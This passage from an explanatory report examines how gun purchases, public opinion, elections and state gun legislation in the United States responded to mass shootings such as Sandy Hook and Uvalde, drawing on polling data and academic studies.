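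The California evidence is more direct, but some first-time handgun buyers probably already had a rifle at home, and the results may not apply to other states. California allowed only one handgun purchase every 30 days, which slows stockpiling. Its reaction was also weak by national standards. Californians bought 25,705 extra handguns, or about nine for every 10,000 adults, while the three million extra guns of all kinds bought nationwide come to roughly 125 for every 10,000. This helps reconcile the 53 percent rise with Levine and McKnight's finding that California had no spike in background checks, while New Hampshire and West Virginia had very large ones. Stockpiling may well have been more common where the laws allowed it.

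### Accidental deaths after Sandy Hook

The extra guns seem to have led to deaths. Levine and McKnight estimate that gun accidents killed about 60 more people than expected, including 20 children, in the months of the surge. The Washington Times (2017) reports another of their estimates, a 27 percent increase, or 57 deaths, including 18 children. Levine and McKnight attribute the deaths to both new guns and old ones that people took out of storage, since searches for "clean gun" also rose. Accidental deaths increased most in the states where sales had jumped most.

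NRA-ILA's *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017) disputes the methods, starting with the choice to study only 2008 to 2015. The choice of years does affect how unusual a spike looks, but this increase is large compared with normal variation. The country had about 519 accidental gun deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, or 216 in five months, and chance alone would usually change that number by about 15. The choice of years also does not easily explain why states with more sales had more deaths. It is less certain that the political debate caused the deaths, because that would require fear of new laws to have caused most of the extra sales.

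### Sales since 2020

The studies of background checks mostly stop in 2016 or 2017, so the evidence for later years is mainly the raw count of checks. FBI checks rose from about 28 million in 2019 to almost 40 million in 2020, a year with a pandemic, nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and a presidential election, but no mass shooting on the scale of Sandy Hook. The monthly record, about 4.7 million, came in March 2021, when gunmen killed eight people in the Atlanta area and ten in Boulder, Colorado, and President Biden called for a ban on assault weapons. But federal pandemic payments of $1,400 a person also began arriving that month, and the total includes many routine checks on permit holders.

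The 2022 attack in Uvalde is a better test. A Democrat was president, 21 people died, and Congress passed a law within weeks, so fear of new laws should have driven sales up. But the annual count fell from about 39 million in 2021 to under 32 million in 2022, and to about 28 million by 2024. A few weeks of higher sales might not show up in annual totals, but another three million guns probably would.

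Many people who wanted a gun had probably bought one in 2020 or 2021. The 2022 law also did not ban any firearms, whereas Obama had asked for an assault weapons ban after Sandy Hook. That ban had little chance of passing the Senate, so buyers in 2013 may have been reacting more to Obama's request than to what Congress was likely to pass.

### Whether buying strengthens the coalition

Buying guns before a ban gives an owner a strong reason to resist it only if he expects registration and confiscation to follow, which is what the NRA told its members to expect. Threat mobilization suggests that people with more guns to lose would fight harder against a ban. But the 1994 assault weapons ban let people keep the guns they already had, and the ban proposed in 2013 would have done the same, so stocking up beforehand protects an owner against much of such a law.

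Sales may help the gun-rights coalition more in court. The Supreme Court said in 2008 that the Second Amendment protects weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, and gun-rights lawyers argue that the millions of AR-15s Americans have bought put those rifles in that category. By that reasoning, each surge in sales makes a ban harder to defend. Several federal appeals courts have nonetheless upheld state bans.

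First-time buyers could enlarge the coalition, but owning a gun does not by itself make someone a gun-rights voter. Lacombe's survey work found that attachment to being a gun owner mattered beyond ownership itself. The sales studies did not track whether new buyers joined an organization or changed how they voted.

Some companies have turned sales directly into money for the NRA. In 2011 the gun maker Ruger promised the NRA one dollar for every gun sold until the group's 2012 annual meeting, and the total came to more than $1.2 million. In 2015 Ruger began a second campaign at two dollars a gun. MidwayUSA, an online retailer of shooting supplies, invites customers to round up their bills and donates the difference to the NRA. Taurus, another gun maker, has offered buyers a free year of NRA membership.

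These sums are small next to the NRA's budget. Even if the NRA had received a dollar for each of the three million extra guns bought after Sandy Hook, the $3 million would have been about 3 percent of the $92 million rise in its revenue in 2013. The San Bernardino attack happened during Ruger's campaign to give the NRA two dollars per gun. If Ruger had made a tenth of the 1.7 million extra guns bought after that attack, it would have owed the NRA $340,000.

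Gun makers can also spend ordinary profits on politics through their PACs and their trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, though nobody has shown that this spending rises after a surge in sales. Their commercial position is unusual because they earn most when customers expect a new law and Congress then fails to pass it.

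## Public opinion and elections after mass shootings

The people who join a gun organization, give to a PAC or buy a rifle after a mass shooting are a small part of the electorate. The Guardian's *US public support for stricter gun controls often increases* (2022) charts two decades in which public support for stricter laws often rose after the deadliest attacks, so a broad turn against gun control doesn't seem to explain Congress's inaction. It is less clear how long the increases last, whose minds change, and whether anyone votes differently as a result.

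### National polls

Since 1990 Gallup has asked Americans whether the laws on selling firearms should be stricter, less strict or kept as they are. The share wanting stricter laws fell from 78 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 2010. It jumped to 58 percent within days of Sandy Hook and fell back to 47 percent in 2014. After Uvalde it reached 66 percent in June 2022, then fell to 57 percent by October.

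*Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2017) describes a long decline in support for gun control in Gallup and Pew polls up to 2015, with brief spikes after Columbine and Sandy Hook. In Gallup's 2023 and 2024 polls, 56 percent wanted stricter laws, well above the 2010 level. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* (Metzl, 2026) reports that support for stricter laws is falling, that more people favor broader gun rights, and that support for a handgun ban is close to a record low. Gun ownership is also rising among liberals and in communities of color, which have historically supported tight gun laws. None of this looks like a sudden turn against gun control after a shooting.

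National polls can't show whose opinions changed, though. A ten-point rise could mean that people of all kinds became a little more supportive, or that Democrats became much more supportive and Republicans didn't change.

### Living near a shooting

Newman and Hartman expected people to support stricter laws more if a mass shooting had happened near their homes, because the danger would feel more real. They mapped 210 public shootings from 1966 to 2015 in which at least three people were killed or injured. They then measured how far each of about 54,000 people in a 2010 survey lived from the nearest earlier attack.

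An otherwise average person had about a 32 percent chance of wanting stricter gun laws if they lived as far from a mass shooting as anyone in the survey, and a 39 percent chance if they lived in the same zip code as one. The effect was larger for attacks with more victims. It disappeared for attacks with fewer than five victims and for those more than 20 years old. Living near a shooting had no effect on opinions about climate change, abortion, gay marriage or immigration, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect shootings happening in liberal places.

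The seven-point difference overstates the effect of a nearby shooting on most people. The most distant people lived in Alaska, up to 870 miles from any attack in the data, but the average distance was 84 miles. Because the model gives each mile about the same effect, moving from the average distance to the scene of a shooting would raise the chance of wanting stricter laws by less than one point.

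Newman and Hartman also used a panel, a survey that questions the same people more than once. Of 9,500 people interviewed in 2010 and again in late 2012, they counted 621 who had a new mass shooting within 100 miles between the two interviews. These people became about six points more likely to want stricter laws than similar people elsewhere. This effect is much larger than the 2010 comparison implies for people at ordinary distances, perhaps because the shootings were recent. Newman and Hartman tested whether Democrats and Republicans reacted differently only in the 2010 surveys, and found no statistically significant difference.

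### Who counts as exposed?

David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalyzed the same panel and reached a different conclusion. They found that Democrats became more supportive of gun control after a nearby shooting and Republicans became less supportive, so the average effect was close to zero (Tufts Now, *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control*, 2019).

The disagreement is largely about who counts as exposed to a shooting. Newman and Hartman counted people as exposed to a new shooting only if it was the nearest one to them in the whole database. Someone living beside Columbine High School would not have counted as exposed to the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, less than 25 miles away, because Columbine was closer. Barney and Schaffner counted anyone who lived within range of a new shooting, which raised the number of exposed people from 621 to 2,592.

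In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, Newman and Hartman (2019) accepted that their original coding was wrong and thanked their critics for finding a separate data error. They objected to the new coding because 70 percent of the 2,592 people had already lived near at least one other mass shooting in the previous ten years. If the first nearby shooting changes people's minds and later ones add little, including so many previously exposed people would hide the effect.

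So they removed everyone who had lived near a shooting in the previous five years. The odds of supporting stricter laws then rose by 27 percent in one model and 41 percent in another. A 27 percent rise in the odds is not a 27 percent rise in support. For someone who starts with a 42 percent chance of wanting stricter laws, it means a chance of about 48 percent:

0.42 ÷ 0.58 × 1.27 ≈ 0.92, and 0.92 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 0.48

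This is again about six points, but the result is fragile. When Newman and Hartman removed everyone exposed in the previous ten years instead of five, the 27 percent rise shrank to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Their explanation implies that the effect should grow, or at least stay the same, as the group becomes less affected by earlier shootings. The stricter rule removed only 153 more people from the exposed group, so the result may depend heavily on a small number of respondents.

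The reply also gives estimates only for the average resident, so it doesn't refute the partisan split. Republicans near a shooting might become warier of gun control because they expect new laws, or because they feel less safe and want a gun. The jump in handgun sales around San Bernardino suggests the second reason matters to some people.

*Critical Events and Attitude Change* (Jon Rogowski and Patrick Tucker, 2019) used a national panel to compare the same Americans' views before and after Sandy Hook, and found neither a rise in support for gun control nor a widening gap between the parties. This is hard to reconcile with the jump to 58 percent that Gallup recorded, although a panel that interviews people again after the first shock has passed could miss a brief spike.

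The three teams disagree about partisan differences, but none found a broad public backlash against gun control. The only group that moved against it was Republicans in Barney and Schaffner's study, and Democrats moving the other way offset them. School shootings may be an exception to the partisan split, since some research finds that they raise support for stricter gun permits among both Republicans and Democrats.

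### An experiment on what politicians say

Politicians might create a partisan split by telling their supporters how to interpret a shooting. Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry tested this in an online survey of 3,000 American adults in the fall of 2024 (Dolan 2026, *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion*). They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing, one read only about a fictional mass shooting, and three read about the shooting and a Republican politician's response. Depending on the group, the politician offered condolences, blamed mental illness and violent criminals, or supported "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily remove guns from someone judged dangerous.

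The politicians' statements did not measurably change support for any of six gun policies, even among Republicans who read a Republican's statement. They also didn't change what people saw as the causes of gun violence. Among people who read no statement, 77 percent supported red flag laws and 56 percent supported a ban on bump stocks. Most Republicans supported every policy except the bump stock ban, which fell just short of a majority.

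The experiment could have missed modest effects. With about 600 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least six points or so, and perhaps ten among Republicans alone. It also showed participants one sentence about an invented attack, whereas after a real one people hear the same arguments for weeks from politicians, television and friends. The result suggests that a single statement by a party politician cannot turn voters against policies they already support, but it doesn't rule out Matthew Lacombe's account of the NRA, which is about messages repeated over decades.

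### Do voters near a shooting change parties?

Support for stricter gun laws would put pressure on legislators if it affected how people voted. *Violence and Voting in the United States* (García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe, 2021) compared counties that had a "rampage-style" school shooting with counties that did not, in presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. Turnout did not change, but the Democratic share of the vote rose by nearly five percentage points in the affected counties. The economist Hasin Yousaf studied mass shootings of all kinds and found that the Republican share fell by two to six points locally.

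In *Mobilize for Our Lives?* (2020), by contrast, Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Baldwin found that school shootings had no effect on turnout or on how officials fared at the polls. They used official records of who registered and who voted, along with the results of local, state and federal races. They also found no effect in neighboring counties, after shootings with more victims, or on daily voter registration across the country.

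A five-point Democratic gain in one county would be remarkable. *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Hassell and Holbein 2024) compares it with research on television advertising, in which an extremely lopsided advertising advantage moved the vote by about half a point. Studies of attitudes also make such a large gain hard to believe. With turnout unchanged, the new votes would have to come mainly from people who changed their minds. If a nearby shooting makes six more people in a hundred want stricter gun laws, nearly all of them would have to switch parties over the issue to produce a five-point gain, and some of them would already have been Democrats.

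### Counties that were already changing

Hassell and Holbein tried to explain why their 2020 results conflicted with the two studies that found large effects. The three teams had counted different kinds of shootings over different years, so Hassell and Holbein first ran the same statistical model on all three sets of shootings. The model estimated a large Democratic gain every time, between 2.6 and 8.7 points, even with the data in which the 2020 study had found no effect. The choice of shootings therefore did not explain the disagreement.

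The model was a difference-in-differences comparison. An invented example shows how it goes wrong when the affected places were already changing faster than the others. In a growing suburban county, Democrats win 44, 46 and 48 percent in three elections. A school shooting follows, and they win 50, 52 and 54 percent in the next three. In counties without a shooting, they win 40 percent every time. The average in the suburb rises from 46 to 52 percent, so the method attributes six points to the shooting:

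(52 − 46) − (40 − 40) = 6

But the county was gaining two points per election before the shooting and kept gaining two points afterwards. The shooting changed nothing.

Hassell and Holbein found that counties that later had a shooting were already becoming more Democratic, while other counties were drifting slightly Republican. They think this is because mass shootings have become more common in recent years and tend to happen in growing areas, which have also moved toward the Democrats. García-Montoya and her colleagues found no Democratic gain from shootings before 2004, and Hassell and Holbein point out that the two groups of counties diverged most clearly after that year.

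They also tested the model on elections held before each shooting, which the shooting couldn't have affected. The model still showed Democratic gains of two to seven points in elections up to 20 years earlier. When they plotted the results election by election, the Democratic vote share in the affected counties rose in an almost straight line, with no visible break at the shooting.

Their remedy was to give each county its own trend:

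Y = county + year + g·t + β·D + error

Y is the Democratic share of the vote. The county term captures lasting differences between places, and the year term captures national swings. The new term is g·t, where t is time and g is how fast that county was already changing. D is 1 if the county has just had a shooting and 0 otherwise, so β measures any departure from the county's own trend. In the invented suburb, g is two points per election and β is zero.

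| Estimated effect of rampage-style school shootings | Change in Democratic share |
|---|---|
| No county trends, counting only the next election | +5.5 points |
| No county trends, counting all later elections | +8.7 points |
| With county trends, counting only the next election | +0.7 points |
| With county trends and other county characteristics, counting only the next election | +0.2 points |

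Neither estimate with county trends differs significantly from zero. Hassell and Holbein could rule out a Democratic gain of more than about 1.5 points from rampage-style school shootings. For mass shootings of all kinds, they could rule out a Democratic gain of more than 1.2 points and a loss of more than 1.6.

If a shooting shifted voters gradually over several elections, adjusting for county trends could remove part of that shift along with the county's ordinary trend and understate the effect. But this doesn't explain why the original model also showed gains in elections held long before the attacks. The evidence favors little or no local effect on the parties' vote shares, though an effect of about one percentage point remains possible and could matter in a very close race.

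A vote for a party is also an imprecise measure of opinion on guns, because voters choose a candidate for many reasons. *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy* cites Yousaf's finding that shootings make gun policy more important to people personally, but notes that research on elections suggests this may not affect how they vote. Someone may want background checks and still vote Republican because of taxes or abortion. State ballot measures on guns avoid this problem, since voters decide on the gun law alone.

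In LSE's *Despite past evidence new research shows gun violence has little impact* (2024), Hassell and Holbein suggest that elections may change so little after mass shootings because the number of shootings has desensitized Americans, but they don't claim to know the reason.

### The enthusiasm gap

Many people attribute the failure of popular gun laws to an "enthusiasm gap", in which gun-rights supporters act on their views more often than gun-control supporters do. If that is true, senators can get more mail against a gun law than for it, even when polls show that most people support it.

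A Pew Research Center survey in January 2013, a month after Sandy Hook, found that 23 percent of people who considered gun rights more important than gun control had given money to an organization involved in gun policy, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first. Fifteen percent of the gun-rights group had contacted a public official about guns, compared with 8 percent of the gun-control group. At those rates, a state would need to favor gun control by about 65 to 35 for its officials to hear from equal numbers on both sides, and by about 82 to 18 for both sides to have equal numbers of donors.

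The gap in contacting officials had reversed by 2017 and 2018, according to the surveys that Goss and Lacombe collected. The gap in giving may have lasted longer, although gun-rights petitions and PAC donations do not consistently surge after shootings.

The claim is harder to test for voting. Metzl argues that interest in gun reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting and then fades, often without raising turnout. Conservative gun owners, he says, vote reliably for pro-gun candidates and punish politicians who make even modest moves toward reform. His example is Tennessee, where a gunman killed four people at a Waffle House in Nashville in April 2018. Months later, voters overwhelmingly elected a governor who had campaigned on removing the state's remaining gun restrictions. However, Tennessee usually elects Republicans by wide margins, so the result doesn't show that guns decided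 the race.

Studies of turnout show no sign that either side votes in larger numbers near a shooting. If gun owners do vote more reliably, they probably did so before the attack, so their advantage would be a steady habit rather than counter-mobilization. A habit may help the gun-rights coalition more, because legislators can anticipate it before any bill reaches a vote.

The advantage should matter most when few people vote. After Colorado tightened its gun laws in 2013, opponents collected enough signatures to force recall elections for two Democratic state senators who had supported the changes. Both lost their seats that September, including the senate president, John Morse, who lost by only about 300 votes. Democrats won both seats back in the regular election of November 2014, when many more people voted.

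Republican legislators face a similar problem in their party primaries, where turnout is usually low and strong supporters of gun rights make up a larger share of voters. Menon and his colleagues suggest that politicians in a polarized country find it safer to protect their reputation as defenders of gun rights than to pass the reforms their constituents want. A Republican who votes against a red flag law may disagree with most of his voters, but he risks little if they still vote for him in November. Voting for the law could lose him the nomination.

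## State gun laws after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, estimate that Republican-controlled state legislatures pass about twice as many laws that make guns easier to buy or carry in the year after a mass shooting as in other years. They found no reliable change in the number of laws that tighten gun rules, whichever party was in control.

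### Counting the laws

Luca and colleagues searched a legal database for firearm bills in all 50 states from 1990 to 2014. They found 20,409 bills, of which 3,199 became law. They matched these with 169 public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. Each shooting killed at least four people and was unrelated to gangs, drugs or a domestic dispute. In conference slides that share the paper's title, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra put the death toll at 940, about 0.1 percent of American gun deaths in those years.

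Luca and colleagues paid paralegals to read a summary of each law and mark whether it loosened or tightened gun rules. Lowering the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 counted as loosening, and making it a felony to fire a gun near a school counted as tightening. Two paralegals coded each law, and they agreed only about half the time. When they agreed that a law loosened or tightened the rules, they were right at least 90 percent of the time, judging by a sample of bills that someone had read in full. The researchers therefore used only the laws on which the pair agreed, 872 that tightened the rules and 312 that loosened them, and set aside the 1,518 on which they disagreed.

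They then ran a difference-in-differences comparison of states with and without a shooting:

expected number of laws = exp(state + year + β × shooting + controls)

Here "shooting" is 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 if not. The state and year terms serve the same purpose as the county and year terms in Hassell and Holbein's model of elections. The controls include unemployment, the party in power and whether the legislature held a regular session. For bills introduced, β is 0.143, which corresponds to 15 percent more bills in the year after a mass shooting.

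Luca and colleagues also repeated their analysis 1,000 times with invented shootings, assigned at random to states and years that had no real one. With the real shootings, the estimated effect on the loosening of gun laws under Republicans was 3.09 times its standard error. Only 1% of the invented sets produced a ratio above 1.73, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What changed in the year after

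The average state considers about 16 firearm bills a year, so a 15 percent rise means two or three more. The increase was larger after deadlier shootings and after those with more television coverage. Each hour of gun-related stories on the main evening news programs in the ten days from the shooting was associated with about 13 percent more bills. But the deadliest attacks get the most coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

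The party in control made a large difference. The percentages below are converted from estimates in the 2019 paper's models with the full set of controls.

| Legislature controlled by | Firearm bills introduced | Laws loosening gun rules | Laws tightening gun rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +49% | +123% | 0% |
| Democrats | +11% | −22% | +1% |
| Neither party (split chambers) | +1% | +15% | −22% |

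Only the Republican figures for bills and for loosening laws are statistically distinguishable from zero. The others have wide margins of error. The margin for tightening laws under Democrats runs from a fall of about 24 percent to a rise of about 33 percent, so Democratic legislatures could well have tightened their laws somewhat more often after shootings without the study detecting it.

After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, the number of laws tightening gun rules rose under both parties. This result comes from only 11 shootings, but they are the kind most people have in mind when they ask why the law didn't change. The average shooting in the data killed between five and six people.

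A doubling of loosening laws is also a small change in absolute terms. The average state passed one every four years, so 123 percent more means roughly one extra law for every three shootings in Republican-run states. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since Republican legislatures pass more of these laws to begin with. The study's finding concerns how much each kind of law increased, and tightening laws were nearly three times as common overall. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* incorrectly describes the finding as meaning that laws passed after a shooting were more likely to loosen gun rules than to tighten them.

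### Why the figure keeps changing

Different accounts of the study put the rise in loosening laws at 75, 100, 115 or 120 percent.

| Version | Rise in loosening laws under Republicans | Effect of one mass-shooting death on bills, compared with one ordinary gun homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Early working paper | 75% | 66 times |
| Revision of October 2016 | 75% | 80 times |
| 2019 working paper | "doubles" in the abstract, 115% in the text | 125 times |
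| Article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020 | 120% | |

Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings* reported the earliest figures, and the next row comes from the abstract of Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2016). The best figure to use is UCLA Anderson Review's for the published article. It agrees with the 2019 paper's estimates, which convert to between 123 and 135 percent depending on the controls. The 115 percent in that paper's text doesn't quite match its table, and "doubles" is a round number.

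Luca and colleagues revised their estimate from 75 percent to 115 or more. They did not explain the change in the 2019 paper, but their comparison with ordinary homicides changed between the same versions, which suggests that they altered the data or the model. The revision matters less than it seems to because the estimate was never precise. In the 2019 paper, the margin of error for the increase in laws that loosen gun restrictions runs from about 34 to 270 percent, which includes every published figure.

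### The agenda and the majority

A mass shooting puts guns on a legislature's agenda, and the majority party decides which bills pass. In Kingdon's terms, the shooting is the problem, while the majority controls the politics and usually already has a policy ready. Poliquin writes in The Conversation, a site where academics explain their research, that mass shootings give each side an opportunity to propose bills that fit its ideology. Democrats tend to blame conditions that lawmakers can change, such as easy access to guns. Republicans tend to blame the attacker, and many argue that armed bystanders could have stopped him.

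In 2019, a year after the Parkland shooting, Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. Representative Chuck Brannan, a Republican, argued that attackers would never know when someone was there to shoot back. Texas also passed a law that year expanding a program that trains teachers to carry weapons, after a student had killed ten people at Santa Fe High School. Gun-control supporters thought both laws made schools more dangerous, while the legislators who passed them saw them as a response to the shootings that would protect children.

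The results for split legislatures support this account. Where each party held one chamber, legislators introduced hardly any more gun bills than usual after a shooting, perhaps because neither side expected to pass anything. If shootings simply made legislators want to talk about guns, they would have introduced more bills there too.

It is harder to explain why Democratic majorities did not pass more laws tightening gun control. Luca and colleagues suggest that until 2014 gun rights were part of the Republican Party's identity in a way that gun control was not for Democrats, so Republicans were readier to pass gun laws after a mass shooting. Gun-rights supporters were also better organized, and for most of that period their coalition had more members and money.

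### Do legislators change their votes?

A majority can pass new laws after a shooting without any legislator changing his mind. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, first released in 2025, Chen and Kappelman (2026) tested whether legislators change their minds after shootings. They scored 14,585 state legislators by their votes on gun bills in all 50 states from 2011 to 2022. The Giffords Law Center, part of the gun-control group Giffords, had already labeled more than 15,000 bills as strengthening, weakening or not affecting gun control. Because Giffords supports gun control, Chen and Kappelman had research assistants recode a sample. The assistants matched Giffords' labels 73.5 percent of the time and each other's 80 percent of the time.

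The scores come from comparing legislators in pairs:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Here p is the probability that legislator i is more supportive of gun control than legislator j, and λ is each legislator's score. If their scores are equal, p is 50 percent, and a one-point gap makes it 73 percent. Chen and Kappelman then used an existing measure of legislators' general ideology to rescale the scores for each state and year, so that they could compare years.

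One study compared 90 legislators whose districts had one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts had none. Legislators' gun-policy scores changed by an average of 0.024 points after a shooting, with a margin of error from −0.105 to 0.152. Scores typically differ between legislators by about 0.73 points, so the study rules out all but small shifts. It found no shift among Democrats or Republicans, among legislators whose districts lay within 100 miles of an attack, or among those whose districts had a school shooting or one with nine or more deaths. Districts also did not elect people with different gun records after a shooting.

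The best-known exception is John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate. He represented Newtown, where the Sandy Hook shooting took place, and helped pass the state's strict new law in 2013. His score moved sharply toward gun control, from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013. But the shooting happened on December 14, 2012, so nearly all of the recorded change seems to have come before it. Chen and Kappelman also found that changes of this size were common among legislators whose districts had no shooting. The shift is therefore better evidence of how noisy one person's score is than of any change in McKinney, though his role in passing the law is documented.

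These results fit well with the work of Luca and colleagues. A Republican legislator who has always favored carrying guns without a permit can vote for such a law without changing his position if the bill comes up for a vote, which is more likely after a shooting.

Because Chen and Kappelman tied the scores in each state and year to a measure of general ideology, their study would largely miss a shift by every member of a legislature at once. They tested only whether legislators near a shooting moved away from their colleagues.

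### Counter-mobilization or party control?

Luca and colleagues did not measure lobbying, letters or donations, so their study can't show why Republican majorities loosened the rules. They leave open whether Republican politicians wanted looser laws themselves and used the attention to pass them, or whether voters and gun-rights groups pressed them to act, which could be counter-mobilization.

They ran a rough test of whether pressure from gun owners was responsible. If it were, laws loosening gun restrictions should increase most in states where more people own guns. They estimated ownership from the share of suicides that involve a gun and found no such pattern. This is some evidence against the pressure explanation, but ownership is a poor measure of political organization, since a state with fewer gun owners could still have an effective gun-rights group.

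Opportunity also explains where the laws passed better than fear does. Gun owners in Republican-run states have little reason to expect stricter laws from their own legislatures. Those in Democratic-run states have more to fear, but they are unlikely to persuade a Democratic majority to loosen the law, so even a strong reaction there would not appear in a count of loosening laws. Some gun owners in Republican states may have feared stricter federal laws, but if that fear spread evenly across the country, the year term in the model would absorb its effect.

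A better test would compare Republican-controlled states with strong and weak gun-rights organizations, or check whether lobbyists had registered to work on gun bills before the majority took them up.

Chen and Kappelman's interviews with five California legislators who had a mass shooting in their districts offer a little evidence about the pressure legislators face. A Republican recalled party leaders warning that speaking about gun control would cost the party "$1,000,000 per Tweet" to defend the seat at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting. If the account is accurate, the immediate pressure came from the party, although party leaders may have been worried about gun owners' votes and money. California is also an extreme case, because the gap between the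 parties on gun votes is wider there than in any other state.

### State laws since 2014

Luca and colleagues' data stop four years before Parkland and cover only the first two years after Sandy Hook, when Everytown was beginning to grow. Poliquin wrote in 2021 that the newer gun-control movement was better placed than earlier ones to push for stricter laws after a shooting. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Giffords counted 179 new gun-control measures after Parkland in more than a dozen states, several with Republican governors. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened gun rules and 14 that loosened them.

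Those proportions are not new, though the numbers look like a reversal. The ratio was three to one in 2020 and 2.8 to one for the laws from 1990 to 2014 on which the paralegals agreed. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is loose. Neither measures how much each law mattered, since a small change in penalties counts the same as an end to carry permits.

Some recent state laws have loosened gun rules substantially. *Gun Rules Advanced in Many States Even Before Recent Shootings*, a 2021 news report on the New York State Senate's website, reports that legislatures in Iowa, Montana, Tennessee and Utah had voted that year to let people carry concealed guns without a permit. Texas also dropped its license requirement in 2021, as Poliquin notes in a later update of his article.

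Texas had two mass shootings in August 2019, in El Paso and in Midland and Odessa, but its legislature did not meet in regular session again until 2021. A study that looks only at the year after a shooting would not connect the new law with those attacks. Chen and Kappelman's list of mass shootings from 2011 to 2022 includes none in Iowa, Montana or Utah, yet Republican majorities there passed the same kind of law.

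Local governments are a clearer case of counter-mobilization. The Trace, a news organization that covers gun violence, counted more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states with "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions, which oppose the enforcement of new gun restrictions, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They adopted these resolutions while gun-control supporters were winning in some states, which is when Meyer and Staggenborg would expect opponents to organize. But they were reacting mainly to the prospect of new laws, and some may never have been near a mass shooting.

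## Places where mass shootings did bring stricter laws

Luca and colleagues found that, on average, states don't reliably tighten their gun laws after a mass shooting. But some legislatures have passed strict laws within weeks of one, including Florida's Republican-majority legislature in 2018. In 1996, Australia's conservative prime minister got the states to agree to strict laws less than two weeks after a mass shooting. Gun owners organized against nearly all of these laws, so their opposition alone can't explain why other bills failed.

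### Congress and the states after Sandy Hook

On April 17, 2013, four months after the school shooting in Connecticut, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. It would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and online. It got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) counts 55 supporters, because Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, switched his vote to no at the last minute so that he could bring the amendment back later.

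Only four Republicans voted yes. The other 41 were exactly enough to block the amendment, so it would have failed even if the four Democrats who opposed it had supported it.

Senators and their critics gave different reasons for the amendment's defeat. In the press release *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi said the amendment fell short of his standard for defending the Second Amendment. The NRA said it would have "criminalized certain private transfers of firearms between honest citizens" (quoted in Clabough, 2013). The amendment exempted family members and covered other private sales only at gun shows or after an advertisement, so a sale between neighbors would have required a check if the gun had been advertised. President Obama blamed senators' worry that a "vocal minority of gun owners" would punish them in later elections, according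 to The Battalion's *US Senate rejects background check amendment* (2013).

Obama's explanation fits the four Democrats best, since all came from states he lost in 2012. Two of them, Mark Begich of Alaska and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, lost their seats in 2014 anyway. So did Kay Hagan of North Carolina and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, Democrats who had voted for the amendment.

Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) recounts how relatives of the Sandy Hook victims lobbied senators at the Capitol. The relatives had better results in Connecticut, where Democratic and Republican leaders negotiated a joint bill. The governor signed it on April 4, 2013, 111 days after the attack. It expanded the state's ban on assault weapons and stopped sales of magazines holding more than ten rounds.

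New York passed its SAFE Act only 32 days after the Sandy Hook shooting. The law widened the state's assault weapons ban, required checks on most private sales and limited magazine capacity. Most of the state's counties passed resolutions against it. People who already owned the newly banned rifles could keep them if they registered them, but many seem to have ignored the rule. By 2015 New Yorkers had registered about 44,000, while the gun industry estimated that the state had as many as a million. Federal courts struck down a rule against loading more than seven rounds into a magazine and upheld most of the rest of the law.

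Laschever measured how much each state's gun laws changed by giving every provision between 0.1 and 8 points according to its importance. Barring people with a drug conviction from buying guns counted for one point, and requiring background checks at gun shows counted for six. No state tightened its laws by more than four points in the 2011–12 sessions, but nine did in 2013–14, led by Maryland (21.1), New York (18.5) and Connecticut (16.8). Eleven states loosened theirs by more than four points in 2013–14, led by Missouri (12.6). The scale draws on one designed by a gun-control organization, so a gun-rights supporter might weigh the provisions differently.

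Laschever then looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied large changes. Eight states had a Democratic government, a weak gun culture (judged by hunting permits, gun dealers and background checks), a strong network of local gun-control groups, and heavy attention from national ones. Seven of them tightened their laws substantially. However, she measured national attention by counting press communications about a state's bills, and national groups have good reason to campaign where they already expect to win.

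Loosening gun laws took fewer favorable conditions than tightening them. All ten states with a Republican government, a strong gun culture and little organized support for gun control loosened their laws after Sandy Hook, whether or not gun-rights groups were active there. Those groups seem to have mattered more where Republicans did not control the whole government. Six such states, including Minnesota and Nevada, had both a strong gun culture and strong local gun-rights groups, and they loosened their laws too.

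### The Colorado recalls

Among the nine states that tightened their laws most, only Colorado had a fairly strong gun culture and weak local gun-control groups. Laschever points to Governor John Hickenlooper, who had belonged to Michael Bloomberg's group of mayors, and to the cinema shooting in Aurora five months before Sandy Hook. After Aurora, legislators shelved several gun-rights bills that had been advancing. In March 2013 the Democratic majority limited magazines to 15 rounds and required checks on private sales. No Republican voted for either measure (Lincoln Daily News 2013).

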